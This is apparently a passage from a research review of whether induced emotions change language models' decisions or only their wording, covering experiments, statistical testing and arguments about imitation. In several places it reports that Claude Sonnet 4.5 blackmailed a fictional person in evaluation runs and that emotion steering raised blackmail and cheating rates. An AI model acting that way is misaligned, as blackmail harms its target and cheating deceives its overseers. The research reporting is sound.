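A second control, asking the observer to rate how *unequal* the split was, would help with both groups. Asking how the observer feels about an unfair split draws attention to the unfairness and away from the cost, which arithmetic doesn't do. If rating the inequality raised punishment just as much as asking about feelings, the effect would come from attention rather than emotion.

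The experiment doesn't rule out an association copied from training text, although *Outraged AI* argues that it does. In human writing, many people say they are furious about an injustice and then act on it. A model that had only learned this pattern would also be more likely to choose punishment after writing −80 for its valence.

The experiment introduces emotion through a question and then through the model's own numerical answer. The researchers also compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with people's explanations. The model used relatively more words about emotion and people used relatively more about fairness, though the difference was modest. The researchers did not score the tone of the models' prose more generally.

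### Emotion in the surrounding text and pictures

An early experiment of this kind showed how easily an effect that any text would have can be attributed to emotional text. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write passages of about 100 words on something that made them feel anxious. They then placed a passage before each question. Six models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude-1, answered an anxiety questionnaire consistently enough for their results to be used, and all six scored higher after an anxious passage than after a neutral one.

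The decision measure came from a test of social bias. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. Compared with no passage, anxious passages made biased answers more likely (a coefficient of 0.62), but neutral passages had about the same effect (0.71), and the difference was not significant.

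The limited evidence for an effect of anxiety is that passages that produced higher questionnaire scores also produced slightly more biased answers, whatever category they belonged to. This did not hold for GPT-4 or Claude-1, and GPT-4 had seen the test questions in training. The test also counts an answer as biased if the model picks either person, whether the grandson or the grandfather, so a passage of irrelevant text might raise the bias score by making a model more likely to guess. The title's claim that anxiety "can induce bias" is therefore weaker than it sounds.

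Emotion can also be part of the situation a model judges. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 disputed situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and added a pleasant or unpleasant emotion to each. In one example, the narrator feels either joy or remorse while buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. Seven models rated how acceptable the action was, from 1 to 7.

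Pleasant emotions mostly raised the ratings and unpleasant ones lowered them. Qwen3 8B's ratings changed the most, rising by 1.21 points and falling by 1.15 points on average. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less, and Gemini's fell slightly when the emotion was pleasant. Human annotators' ratings showed no systematic shift.

Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what somebody deserves, arranged in groups of four. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your birthday, but not because you cheated on him. Each group has two reasonable claims and two unreasonable ones, and a model should rate the reasonable pair higher on average. With emotion added, the order reversed in up to 20% of groups. A reversal means only that the unreasonable pair had the higher average, though the abstract describes it as a reversed moral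 judgement. A model could produce one by giving the reasonable pair an average of 4.5 and the unreasonable pair an average of 5, without rating any claim as clearly right or wrong.

The researchers wanted the emotion to be incidental to the action, but one template begins "Out of [emotion]", which makes the emotion a motive. Most people would think it matters whether someone cut off a relative out of anger or compassion. Remorse, though unpleasant, also raised acceptability, perhaps because it suggests the narrator knows they did wrong. Some of the shift may therefore be a response to information about the narrator. However, people did not show a similar shift, which counts against this as a full explanation.

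*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), a study of investment advice, separates a model's judgement from its choice more directly. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose between a bond and a stock. The bond always paid $3. A good stock paid $10 with a probability of 75% and otherwise lost $10, and for a bad stock the probabilities were reversed. The models weren't told which kind of stock they had, so they had to learn it from the payouts.

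If *q* is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payout is

5*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 5

This exceeds $3 only when *q* is above 0.8. If good and bad stocks are equally likely at the start, one payout of $10 raises *q* to 0.75 and a second raises it to 0.9. A model that maximizes its average earnings should therefore stay with the bond after one good result and switch to the stock after two. The decision is often close, since after one good result the stock is worth only 50 cents less on average than the bond.

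Before each choice, the model received a picture and described what past events it brought to mind. The pictures ranged from a successful marriage proposal to a losing sports team, and the instructions described them as unrelated to the investment. Pleasant pictures still raised the share of stock choices by 16.8 percentage points compared with unpleasant ones. The models' estimates of *q* hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values.

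So the models could still work out the odds, but they acted on them differently. This is almost the reverse of a tone-only effect, because the models' stated judgement stayed the same while their choices changed. A researcher who tested only whether the models understood the investment would have concluded that the pictures had no effect.

The order of the questions complicates this finding. Normally the model saw the picture, chose, learned the payout and only then estimated *q*. When Zheng asked for the estimate directly after the picture, both the estimates and the choices shifted. Zheng lists this change of order among the checks that the main result passed, and reports the shift in the estimates in a footnote. In the normal order, the estimates may have been stable partly because they came later and the model had seen the payout by then, not only because it understood the odds well.

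Zheng also measured the sentiment of what the models wrote about the pictures. Once he accounted for that sentiment, the picture no longer had a significant effect. Even for the same picture, a model was more likely to choose the stock when its description was more positive. This is one of the few experiments to measure emotion in a model's own text and then a choice in the same run. A picture of Warren Buffett with piles of cash may evoke successful investments as well as pleasant feelings, but associations with investing can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared with unrelated topics such as sport.

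Training had a similar effect to the pictures. Zheng trained versions of GPT-4o mini on invented financial news. The version trained on good news chose the stock 59% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on bad news. For versions trained on positive and negative restaurant reviews, also invented, the figures were 51% and 42%. Restaurant reviews contain little information about stocks, so positive text in general probably has some effect, though a much smaller one than relevant news.

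### When choices tend to move

The experiments differ in where the emotion was and in how much anyone knows about the tone of the output.

| Experiment | Where the emotion was | Tone of the model's own text |
|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues, preferences | Activations on the words for some options | Not measured; one-letter answers |
| Sofroniew and colleagues, blackmail and cheating | Activations throughout the task | Judged by reading transcripts |
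| Tak and colleagues | The prompt, or the activations | Described but not scored |
| Lin and colleagues | Activations on every token | Not scored |
| Wu and colleagues, *Outraged AI* | A question about feelings, and the model's rating | Emotion words counted in one model's reasoning |
| Coda-Forno and colleagues | A passage before the question | Not scored; anxiety questionnaire only |
| Saim and Jiang | The situation being judged | Not measured; numerical ratings |
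| Zheng | A picture, then the model's description of it | Sentiment of the description scored |

Some conditions recur in the experiments where emotion changed a model's choices. These conditions, described below, come from comparing studies and not from a direct test, because the experiments used different models, tasks and strengths of emotion, and none varied them all separately.

Emotion seems more likely to affect a choice when it is close to the decision. In most of these experiments, the emotion was in the option itself, directly before the question, or present throughout the task. The angry scene came before dozens of draws in an unrelated card game, and it hardly changed average scores. Zheng's reordering of the questions is the most direct evidence, since the probability estimates changed when they came straight after the picture.

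An emotional sentence rarely changed accuracy much even when it came directly before an exam question, probably because the model already had a firm answer. Emotion changed choices more easily when the model was undecided. Claude blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs without any steering, which left plenty of room for the rate to rise or fall. Saim and Jiang chose situations that people disagree about, and Zheng found that pictures had the strongest effect when the models were least confident.

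An emotion also seems more likely to change a model's choice if it is associated with a particular action, such as fear with avoiding a gamble, anger with punishing a cheat, or desperation with breaking a rule when time is running out. Whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant often predicts the choice less well. Pleasantness largely explained which vectors raised Claude's preference ratings, but happiness and sadness both made blackmail less likely.

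More capable models were often harder to influence through text and pictures. Larger models changed their moral ratings less, and the pictures affected the GPT-5 models less than the GPT-4 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was highly capable when Sofroniew and colleagues tested it, yet weak steering raised its blackmail rate by 50 percentage points. A capable model may be better at recognising that an emotional remark is irrelevant, but steering directly changes the activations it uses to decide what to do, so there is no remark to recognise.

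## Could an apparently unchanged decision be a failure of the test?

Yes, the test can fail in several ways. An emotion can shift a model's probabilities without changing the option it picks, or change many answers without changing the average. It can also wear off before the decision, and a study may have too few runs to detect a real change. Most of these problems have known remedies, and some require little more than publishing results the researchers already have.

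### Confident answers absorb a push

A convenient scale for small changes in a choice is log-odds. If an option has probability *p*, its log-odds are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, positive above that and negative below it. A model computes a raw score for each option before it produces probabilities. Lowering one option's score by 1 lowers its log-odds by exactly 1, however likely the option was. The effect on its probability depends heavily on what that probability was at the start, as this constructed example of a choice between two options shows.

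| Probability before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after a drop of 1 | Probability after | Still the likelier option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 3.89 | 2.89 | 95% | Yes |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.39 | 60% | Yes |
| 55% | 0.20 | −0.80 | 31% | No |

The same push reverses only the last choice. If the model found every question on a test easy, a researcher who recorded only the letter it chose at temperature zero would see no effect, even though the emotion had shifted the answer probabilities on every question.

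Random sampling can still miss a small change in the probability of a choice. At temperature one, a model that gives an option a 98% probability has about a 70% chance of picking it in all of 18 runs, and one that gives it 95% still has about a 40% chance. If the model answers immediately, the researcher can avoid this problem by recording the probabilities. If it reasons in writing first, the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the answer letter appears, so the researcher has to repeat the whole run many times and count the answers.

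Confident answers may also receive a smaller push in the first place. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, added irrelevant text to 1,690 exam questions and compared a model's initial uncertainty about each question with the change in its accuracy. The correlation was modest, at 0.21 when they used separate samples for the two measurements, but it also appeared on the log-odds scale. Accuracy on uncertain questions therefore seems to change more for some reason besides having more room to change.

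Very hard tests have a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 answered only 3.8% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam correctly, so added text could hardly lower its score. A political questionnaire also reveals little when a model's answers are almost fixed, as they were for two of the three models that Hollbeck and colleagues steered.

### Equal accuracy can hide answer flips

Suppose a model answers 1,273 medical questions twice, once after a neutral sentence and once after an angry one. With the angry sentence, 42 answers go from right to wrong and 37 go from wrong to right. The model gets five fewer questions right, so accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points, which most readers would call no change. But correctness has changed on 79 questions, or 6.2% of the test.

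In real comparisons, models with similar accuracy often get different questions right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) used public results to compare compressed models, which are shrunk to run with less computing power, with their originals. Across 1,707 comparisons, each on a particular test, the median share of questions whose correctness changed was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

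Even a count of these changes can be too low, because it leaves out switches from one wrong answer to another. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) examines a system that searches a collection of documents before it answers. When the collection grew, 40 questions on one test changed from one stable answer to another. The standard scoring, which accepts only an exact match with a reference answer, missed 35 of these changes because it marked both answers wrong. A user who asked one of those 35 questions before and after the collection grew would still have seen the answer change.

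Zhao and colleagues published accuracy for each emotion but not how many answers changed. They acknowledge that an average change near zero often reflects small gains and losses that cancel out. The gains from choosing an emotion for each question also suggest this. Their stable scores therefore don't show that a user's emotion rarely changes an answer.

### Any added sentence changes some answers

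The opposite mistake is to attribute every changed decision to emotion. Zhang and colleagues put random strings of letters in front of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its chance of answering a given question correctly rose or fell by an average of 4.3 percentage points. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, it fell by an average of 19.7 points.

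Those figures are corrected for chance. The researchers asked each question 20 times without added text, then randomly drew two artificial conditions from those answers. Any difference between the two artificial conditions had to be noise, so the researchers subtracted the average difference from the change they had measured.

Most of the added texts were 10,000 tokens long, but even 10 tokens of nonsense made some answers unstable. The emotional sentences that Zhao and colleagues used were also roughly 10 tokens long. Their baseline had no added sentence, so some of the changes they measured may have come from adding a sentence of any kind.

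Zhang and colleagues also review earlier work on prompt wording. Sclar and colleagues (2024) shifted accuracy by up to 76% by changing a prompt's format while keeping its meaning. Salinas and Morstatter (2024) found that adding a single space at the end of a prompt can change the answer. Newer models may be steadier, since GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested without reasoning, though wording still affected it.

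A fair test of anger needs a neutral sentence of the same length in the same position. If the angry user writes "I am absolutely furious about this problem", the neutral user could write "I am sitting at my desk today". Because these sentences differ in wording as well as emotion, the researcher also needs to measure how many answers change when one neutral sentence is replaced with another.

In the constructed example, 79 answers changed correctness between the neutral and angry versions. If 75 also change between two neutral versions, few of the changes can be attributed to anger. If only 20 do, anger probably had an effect even though accuracy barely changed. Using several neutral and several angry sentences would keep the result from depending on one odd phrase.

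Repeating the prompt gives another useful baseline. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that closed models changed their answers about as often when the options were reordered as when the same question was repeated in the same order. Only GPT-6 Luna was clearly more sensitive to reordering. Without the repeats, a researcher would have blamed the order for changes that happen anyway.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

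Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. For two independent groups of *n* runs each, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when the effect, measured in standard deviations, is at least about

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

With 18 runs per condition, this gives *d* = 0.93, and an exact calculation for a t-test gives slightly more. An effect of half a standard deviation, which many psychologists would call medium, would produce a significant result only about three times in ten.

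Ho and colleagues did somewhat better with their 18 seeds because they compared angry and neutral games in pairs. For 18 pairs, the threshold is about 0.7 standard deviations of the difference between paired games. Pairing helps only to the extent that games with the same seed turn out alike, and when a model samples at temperature one, they can diverge after a few draws.

A non-significant result can be compatible with a wide range of effects. For example, anger lowered the Qwen2.5 7B Query agent's score by 5.9 points in the second block of 20 draws, with a *p*-value of 0.108. Those two numbers imply a 90% confidence interval from about −12 to 0. The result is therefore compatible with almost no effect, but also with six more bad draws out of 20, which is more than twice the difference between happy and sad people in the human experiments.

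More questions don't always solve the problem. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) separates the variation between training runs from the noise in a finite set of test items, and adding items reduces only the noise. In the paper's main example, two runs per method gave about a 3% chance of showing that two training methods performed equally well within a margin of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. An 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

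A test of one model trained to be calm or warm covers only one training run, however many questions the model answers. Training again with a different random seed could produce a model with different weaknesses. Likewise, 100 draws in a card game are not 100 independent observations, because each draw depends on what the agent has already seen.

### Testing for equivalence

An experiment can show that an effect is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends an equivalence test for this purpose. Drug regulators have long used such tests to decide whether a generic drug behaves like the original.

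The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant in practice. The researcher then runs two tests, one for whether the data rule out a fall larger than the margin and one for whether they rule out a rise larger than the margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researcher concludes that the two conditions are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side.

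For answers to the same *N* questions, let *g* again be the number of gains and *l* the number of losses. The standard error of the change in accuracy is

*SE* = √(*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²/*N*) / *N*

In the constructed example, *g* is 37, *l* is 42 and *N* is 1,273, so the standard error is 0.70 percentage points. The 90% interval is the observed change of −0.39 points plus or minus 1.645 × 0.70, or about −1.5 to +0.8. If the researcher chose a margin of 2 points beforehand, the two conditions have equivalent accuracy. With a margin of 1 point, the result would be inconclusive.

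Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests* that combining this test with an ordinary test for a difference gives four possible results. The table illustrates them with constructed data and a margin of 2 points.

| Questions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | 90% interval for the change in accuracy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,273 | 42 | 37 | −1.5 to +0.8 | Equivalent, with no detectable difference |
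| 219 | 7 | 6 | −3.2 to +2.3 | Inconclusive |
| 20,000 | 660 | 581 | −0.7 to −0.1 | A real loss, but smaller than the margin |
| 1,273 | 59 | 20 | −4.2 to −1.9 | A real loss, possibly larger than the margin |

An ordinary significance test would show "no significant difference" in each of the top two rows, but only the row with 1,273 questions has enough data to support a claim of equivalence. The inconclusive row has 219 questions, the number Zhao and colleagues used to compare human-written and machine-written sentences.

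Analysing the answers in pairs is important. If the model's accuracy is around 80% and the researcher treats the two sets of 1,273 answers as unrelated samples, the interval widens to about −3.0 to +2.2 and the test fails. The extra width comes from differences in difficulty between questions, which cancel out when the researcher compares the two answers to each question.

Researchers can also work out beforehand how many questions they need. If *q* is the expected share of questions whose correctness changes and *m* is the margin, Lakens's formula for paired data gives 80% power at about

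*N* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × *q* / *m*²

when the true difference is zero. With 6.2% of answers changing and a margin of 2 points, that is about 1,330 questions, so the constructed study is slightly too small. Halving the margin would require four times as many.

Singh publishes similar requirements for well-known tests, but his formula uses 0.84 where Lakens's uses 1.28. If the true difference is zero, this gives about 60% power rather than the 80% he states, because the estimate has to be far enough from both ends of the margin. For one comparison in which 17.7% of answers changed, Singh calls for 2,730 questions, while Lakens's formula gives about 3,780.

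The equivalence margin is a judgement, and a wide margin makes equivalence easy to prove. Tomek and colleagues suggest basing it on the effect that would matter to the theory. In their example, a rise in acidity of 0.3 pH units could explain muscle fatigue, so ruling out a change of more than 0.1 units would count against that explanation.

The same approach would work for the card game, where mood changed people's scores by about five points in the second block. A margin of two points, or one draw, would be reasonable. For the Qwen2.5 7B Query agent, whose scores varied a lot, showing equivalence within that margin would take about 460 pairs of games.

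*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin within which its data establish equivalence, instead of relying on a single margin. It does this because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant. In the constructed example, the smallest margin is about 1.5 points, so a reader who thinks that a loss of one point matters can see that the study hasn't ruled it out.

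Individual decisions can still change when accuracy is equivalent. The constructed model passes the test at a 2-point margin even though 79 answers changed between right and wrong. To claim that emotion doesn't change individual answers, a researcher would need a second margin that limits how many more answers an angry sentence may flip than a neutral one.

### Tone in one text, decisions in another

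A null result can also mean that the induction failed. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on moral judgement, makes this point about attempts to change how people think. Of its 109 effect sizes, 51 came from studies that reported no manipulation check. Almost all the reported checks succeeded, perhaps partly because researchers are more likely to publish successful ones.

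A successful check may still measure the wrong thing. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* warns that when participants recall an emotional event and then rate it, the rating may show only that they remembered a suitable event. The ratings Ho and colleagues collected before the card games have the same limitation.

*Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* recommends testing an induction in a separate pilot study, because a check within the main experiment may be less trustworthy. The concern is reasonable for language models too, since asking models to rate their feelings made them punish unfairness more often in *Outraged AI*.

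Researchers can largely avoid this choice with language models, because a conversation is just text. They can copy the conversation at round 60, ask the copy to describe its situation, and let the original game continue without the question. Raters can then score the copy's reply for anger, along with any notes the agent wrote as it played.

### Effects that fade or cancel

Emotions induced in people fade at different rates. Kuijsters, Redi and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Sadness and Anxiousness through Visual Media*, asked participants about their mood every two minutes for eight minutes. Film clips produced a longer-lasting negative mood than a slideshow. *Low Mood Leads to Increased Empathic Distress at Seeing Others’ Pain* reports a study in which sadness was still higher than in the neutral condition when measured again after the task. A null result would have been much easier to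 interpret in that study than in one that measured mood only at the start.

An emotional scene can lose influence on a language model as new text follows it, but not simply because time passes. In the card games, the amount of text between the scene and each choice depended on the agent. The ReAct agent's reasoning accumulated in the conversation, while the software deleted the Query agent's messages after each round. Comparing these agents in late rounds therefore also compares different amounts of intervening text.

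If an effect fades, an average over the whole task will understate it. Suppose anger lowers an agent's score by six points in the first block of 20 draws and has no effect in the other four blocks. The average loss is then 1.2 points per block, which a study of 18 games would almost certainly miss. Scoring each block separately would help, as would repeating the emotional scene halfway through some games. If the decision changed only after the repeat, the first scene had probably lost its influence.

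Averages can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. Anger reduced early exploration in two of the Query agents and increased it in the other two, so the average effect is *d* = −0.21, while the average absolute effect is 0.65. Averaging across emotions or steering strengths can hide effects in the same way. For example, anger's effect on Claude's blackmail rate rose and then fell as steering strength increased.

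Chance also produces effects in both directions. With 18 games per condition, the standard error of *d* is about a third, so the smaller of the two increases (0.33) could easily be noise. A researcher who keeps dividing the results by model, emotion and stage will eventually find something significant by chance. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the subgroups before looking at the data, then testing any surprising pattern again on new runs.

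### What a convincing study should report

Singh proposes that researchers who claim two models are equivalent should state a margin, test it on paired results, report flips beside the net change, compare the number of questions with the number required, and publish the result for every question. He also audited 16 published claims of equivalence for compressed models. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance, or with question-by-question results for the tasks it relied on.

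A study should also report how its script finds the answer in a reply. When Singh changed only this rule for one model on GSM8K, the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same replies. Emotional replies may be especially prone to this problem, because the answer may appear in the middle of a rant. Discarding replies that the script can't read could also remove the ones that emotion affected most.

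A study that claims a tone-only effect should report at least the following:

- Tone scores for text the model wrote in the same run as the decision and close to it, with human ratings of a sample.
- Results for emotional sentences, several neutral sentences of the same length, and exact repeats of the neutral prompts. For steering, random vectors of the same length replace the neutral sentences.
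- The number of answers that went from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong answer to another, or every changed choice if there is no right answer.
- The probability of each option, or how often the model chose it over many runs.
- A margin chosen in advance, the 90% interval, and the number of independent runs as well as the number of questions.
- Separate results for each model, each emotion and each stage of a long task.
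- At least one other decision that the same induction does change, to show that it was strong enough to affect a choice.
- The prompts, the full replies, the rule for extracting answers, and the number of replies that the script could not read.

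## Do tone-only effects show imitation, or only separate pathways for tone and decisions?

A tone-only effect could mean that a model's emotion is imitation, or that separate internal processes set its tone and its decisions. Several other explanations also fit, so the effect alone does not establish any of them. It counts most clearly against the idea that the model is imitating all of an emotional person's behavior, because an angry or frightened person would often make different decisions too.

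### The argument for imitation

Written out in full, the argument from a tone-only effect to imitation runs as follows:

1. If a model had an emotional state such as anger, that state would change its decisions as well as its wording.
2. In a tone-only effect, the wording changes and the decisions do not.
3. So the emotional wording does not come from such a state.
4. Emotional wording that does not come from such a state reproduces patterns in human text.
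5. So the emotional wording is imitation.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about personality. It found that assigning a personality to a model changed how the model described itself but hardly changed what it did, and concluded that the traits probably come from "surface-level pattern matching". A forum post, *Why I Believe LLMs Do Not Have Human-like Emotions*, draws this conclusion about emotion, arguing that a chatbot's angry outburst is not tied to an internal state in the way a person's would be. The writer later conceded that the post was not strong but stood by that claim.

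*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) makes a claim similar to the first premise. It argues that emotions in living things interpret a situation and then reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation in response. It accepts that the emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly interpret the situation, but finds that they change the output without that wider reorganisation. Ho and colleagues, whose card games produced something fairly close to a tone-only effect, don't conclude that the models were imitating emotion.

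The first premise is too strong. An angry chemist still knows that mercury is liquid at room temperature, and in the human card games mood reliably affected only one of the five blocks. A more defensible premise is that an emotional state would change the same kinds of decision in a model as in people, such as whether to accept an unfair offer. Even this assumes that a model's state would work like a person's. Decision speed, for example, has no obvious equivalent in a program that does about the same amount of computation for every token. The closest might be how much the model writes before it answers.

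The second premise is an observation, so it is only as reliable as the test that produced it. If the model gave its answer a very high probability, the log-odds could have shifted a lot without changing its choice.

Under step 4, the only alternative to a state that guides decisions is imitation, but a state could also exist and affect only wording. Step 4 would then be false, and the conclusion would not follow even if the earlier steps were true.

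### A parallel from personality

Han and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then tested their behaviour on tasks adapted from psychology. In the risk-taking test, a model is told that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them, then chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over. In the sycophancy test, it answers a moral dilemma and is then given the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers record whether it changes its answer.

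The models' self-descriptions predicted their behaviour poorly. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists expect in people, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers then used prompts to give the models an agreeable or a self-controlled personality, and wrote each prompt in three ways. They measured how the models described themselves, not the tone of their ordinary replies. They used a statistical model to estimate from a language model's answers or behaviour whether it had received the assigned personality.

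| Assigned personality | Coefficient for the matching self-description | Coefficient for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | Sycophancy: −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-controlled | 2.2 to 2.9 | Risk-taking: −0.14 to 0.20 |

A coefficient of 4 means that a rise of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplies the odds that the model had the agreeable prompt by about 55. A coefficient of 0.32 corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.4. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the self-description estimates used six traits at once and the behaviour estimates used a single score, but the gap is still very wide. At least one of the sycophancy results was statistically significant, so the prompts may have had a small effect on behaviour.

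This is good evidence that what a model says about itself can change without much change in what it does, but weaker evidence about why. A model told it is agreeable needs little more than the prompt to rate itself as considerate, but it has to work out what agreeableness implies for a disputed moral dilemma. When the implication is plain, a prompt can change behaviour a great deal. For example, Tak and colleagues found that a description of fear nearly stopped Qwen3 4B from gambling.

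The result may also depend on the model. Links between traits and behaviour matched the direction seen in humans 82% of the time in Qwen3 235B, the only model clearly above chance, compared with 68% in GPT-4o and 64% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Han and colleagues tested models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, so their results don't show whether models that reason first have the same gap.

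### Imitating a style and imitating a person

Suppose a customer asks a friend to write an angry letter to a builder. The friend could put the customer's message in angry words, or could imagine being the customer and end up threatening to cancel the contract, which wasn't in the customer's message. The friend is imitating an angry customer in both cases, but changes the decision only in the second.

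A model that imitates only an angry style uses the wording of angry text but makes the same decisions it would have made otherwise. If it imitates an angry person, it also does what that person would do. A model could learn either kind of imitation from human text. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that to predict such text well, a model has to capture how a frustrated customer phrases things and also that a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one.

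A tone-only effect therefore fits imitation of style, but it counts against full imitation of a person if the emotion would change the same decision in people. Anyone who uses such effects to support the imitation account needs to explain why the model copies how angry people talk but not how they decide, when it learned from text that contains both.

The prompt's wording may partly explain why tone changes when decisions do not. "Answer in a rage" is an instruction about style, so a cooperative model changes its style. Tak and colleagues' fear prompt described the model itself as afraid, and the model imitated a frightened person's decision but not their style. Models may be able to imitate either one, depending on what the prompt seems to call for.

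For the same reason, a changed decision doesn't refute imitation. A model that imitates a frightened person well will gamble less, whether or not it has any state resembling fear. Checking whether the change matches human behaviour doesn't help much either. In Lin and colleagues' strategy games, steering shifted the models' choices, but often in directions that people would not take. This mismatch could come from a poor imitation of human emotion or from a state unlike any human one.

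Sofroniew and colleagues respond to the objection that emotion vectors are "just" character simulation. They argue that because a language model works by playing the Assistant, whatever it uses to represent characters also determines how it behaves. Their steering experiments support this, since emotion vectors changed Claude's preferences and how often it cheated. But they accept that the model is simulating a character and dispute only that the simulation is unimportant. Imitation can have serious consequences, since blackmail by Claude would harm its victim even if the desperation behind it was copied.

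Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that existing experiments do not properly separate valence (pleasant or unpleasant states) from role-play, preferences and judgements about what is good. In one study he examines, Ren and colleagues (2026) put two conversations into a model's context as if it had taken part in them, then asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". Across 56 models the answers were fairly coherent, and more so in larger models. But a model could give coherent answers by working out which conversation an assistant like itself ought to prefer, so coherence alone doesn't show that the model was in a pleasant state.

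### How far should a tone-only effect move an opinion?

A constructed example shows how little a single result settles. Suppose someone thinks that imitation of style and an emotion-like state with separate pathways are equally likely. They expect a tone-only effect with probability 0.9 if the model imitates style, and with probability 0.6 if it has the state. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after the effect appears:

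new odds = old odds × (0.9 / 0.6) = 1 × 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 equal a probability of 60%, so the result has raised the probability of imitation from 50% to 60%. A second, independent study with the same outcome would raise it to 69%, but studies with similar prompts and related models are not fully independent.

Including imitation of a person as a third explanation changes the result. Suppose it has the same prior probability as each of the other two, and predicts a tone-only effect with probability 0.2. Assume also that the tone has changed, so the only uncertainty is whether the decision changed too.

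| Explanation | Before | Chance of a tone-only effect | After a tone-only effect | After a changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of style | 33% | 0.9 | 53% | 8% |
| Imitation of a person | 33% | 0.2 | 12% | 62% |
| Emotion-like state with separate pathways | 33% | 0.6 | 35% | 31% |

The combined probability of the two kinds of imitation starts at 67%. It falls to 65% after a tone-only effect and rises to 69% after a changed decision. With these numbers, the experiment's result greatly affects which kind of imitation is more likely but barely changes the probability that the emotion is imitation.

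Someone who believes that an emotional state nearly always changes decisions might instead put the chance of a tone-only effect at 0.1 under that explanation. Even odds would then move to 90:10 in favor of style imitation alone. Much of the disagreement over what tone-only effects mean is therefore about the first premise of the argument, and repeating the same experiment won't resolve it.

### Other reasons why decisions might hold steady

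Reichman and colleagues' steering experiments offer some support for the separate-pathways account, because they changed a model's emotional reading of a text more than the rest of its representation. But the experiments did not test decisions.

A single shared signal could also change tone without changing decisions, because a reply has hundreds of words where tone can shift, while a multiple-choice answer is a single choice. Suppose each word in a 200-word reply has a 2% chance of being emotional, which gives four emotional words on average. Raising the log-odds of an emotional word by 1 increases that chance to 5.3%, or between ten and eleven words per reply, which readers would probably notice. The same increase in log-odds would seldom reverse a single confident choice.

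If that is right, the decision should start to shift when the emotional influence is stronger or the options are more evenly matched. Tone should change before the decision or at the same time. Sofroniew and colleagues report a result that fits this prediction: when they subtracted the "calm" vector, visible signs of emotion generally increased with steering strength. Their result for the "desperate" vector fits less well, because it raised cheating at a strength where they saw no clear emotion in the transcript.

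A change in tone alone therefore doesn't show that tone and decisions have separate pathways. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when a brain injury damages one ability and spares another, because the damaged ability may have been the more fragile of the two. They look for another patient with the reverse pattern, which for language models would be an emotion that changes the decision but not the tone. Claude's cheating under the "desperate" vector looks like such a case, but the researchers judged its tone by reading transcripts, and the closest examples of tone-only effects come from other models and tasks. A researcher who can't find both patterns in one model could instead switch off whatever produces the tone and check whether the emotion still affects the decision.

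Post-training might also keep decisions stable. Developers reward correct and consistent answers, so a model could learn to keep its answer when a conversation turns emotional, even as its wording changes with the mood. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, the version before post-training. The two had similar preferences overall, but the post-trained model consistently liked harmful tasks less.

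The two models also had similar patterns of emotion vector activity just before they replied, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. Post-training had increased the activity of vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and reduced that of "playful" and "spiteful". It had therefore changed both emotional activity and some choices, but the comparison doesn't show whether it also made choices less sensitive to emotion. To find out, researchers would have to induce the same emotion in both versions and compare how far their decisions shifted.

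### Emotion circuits

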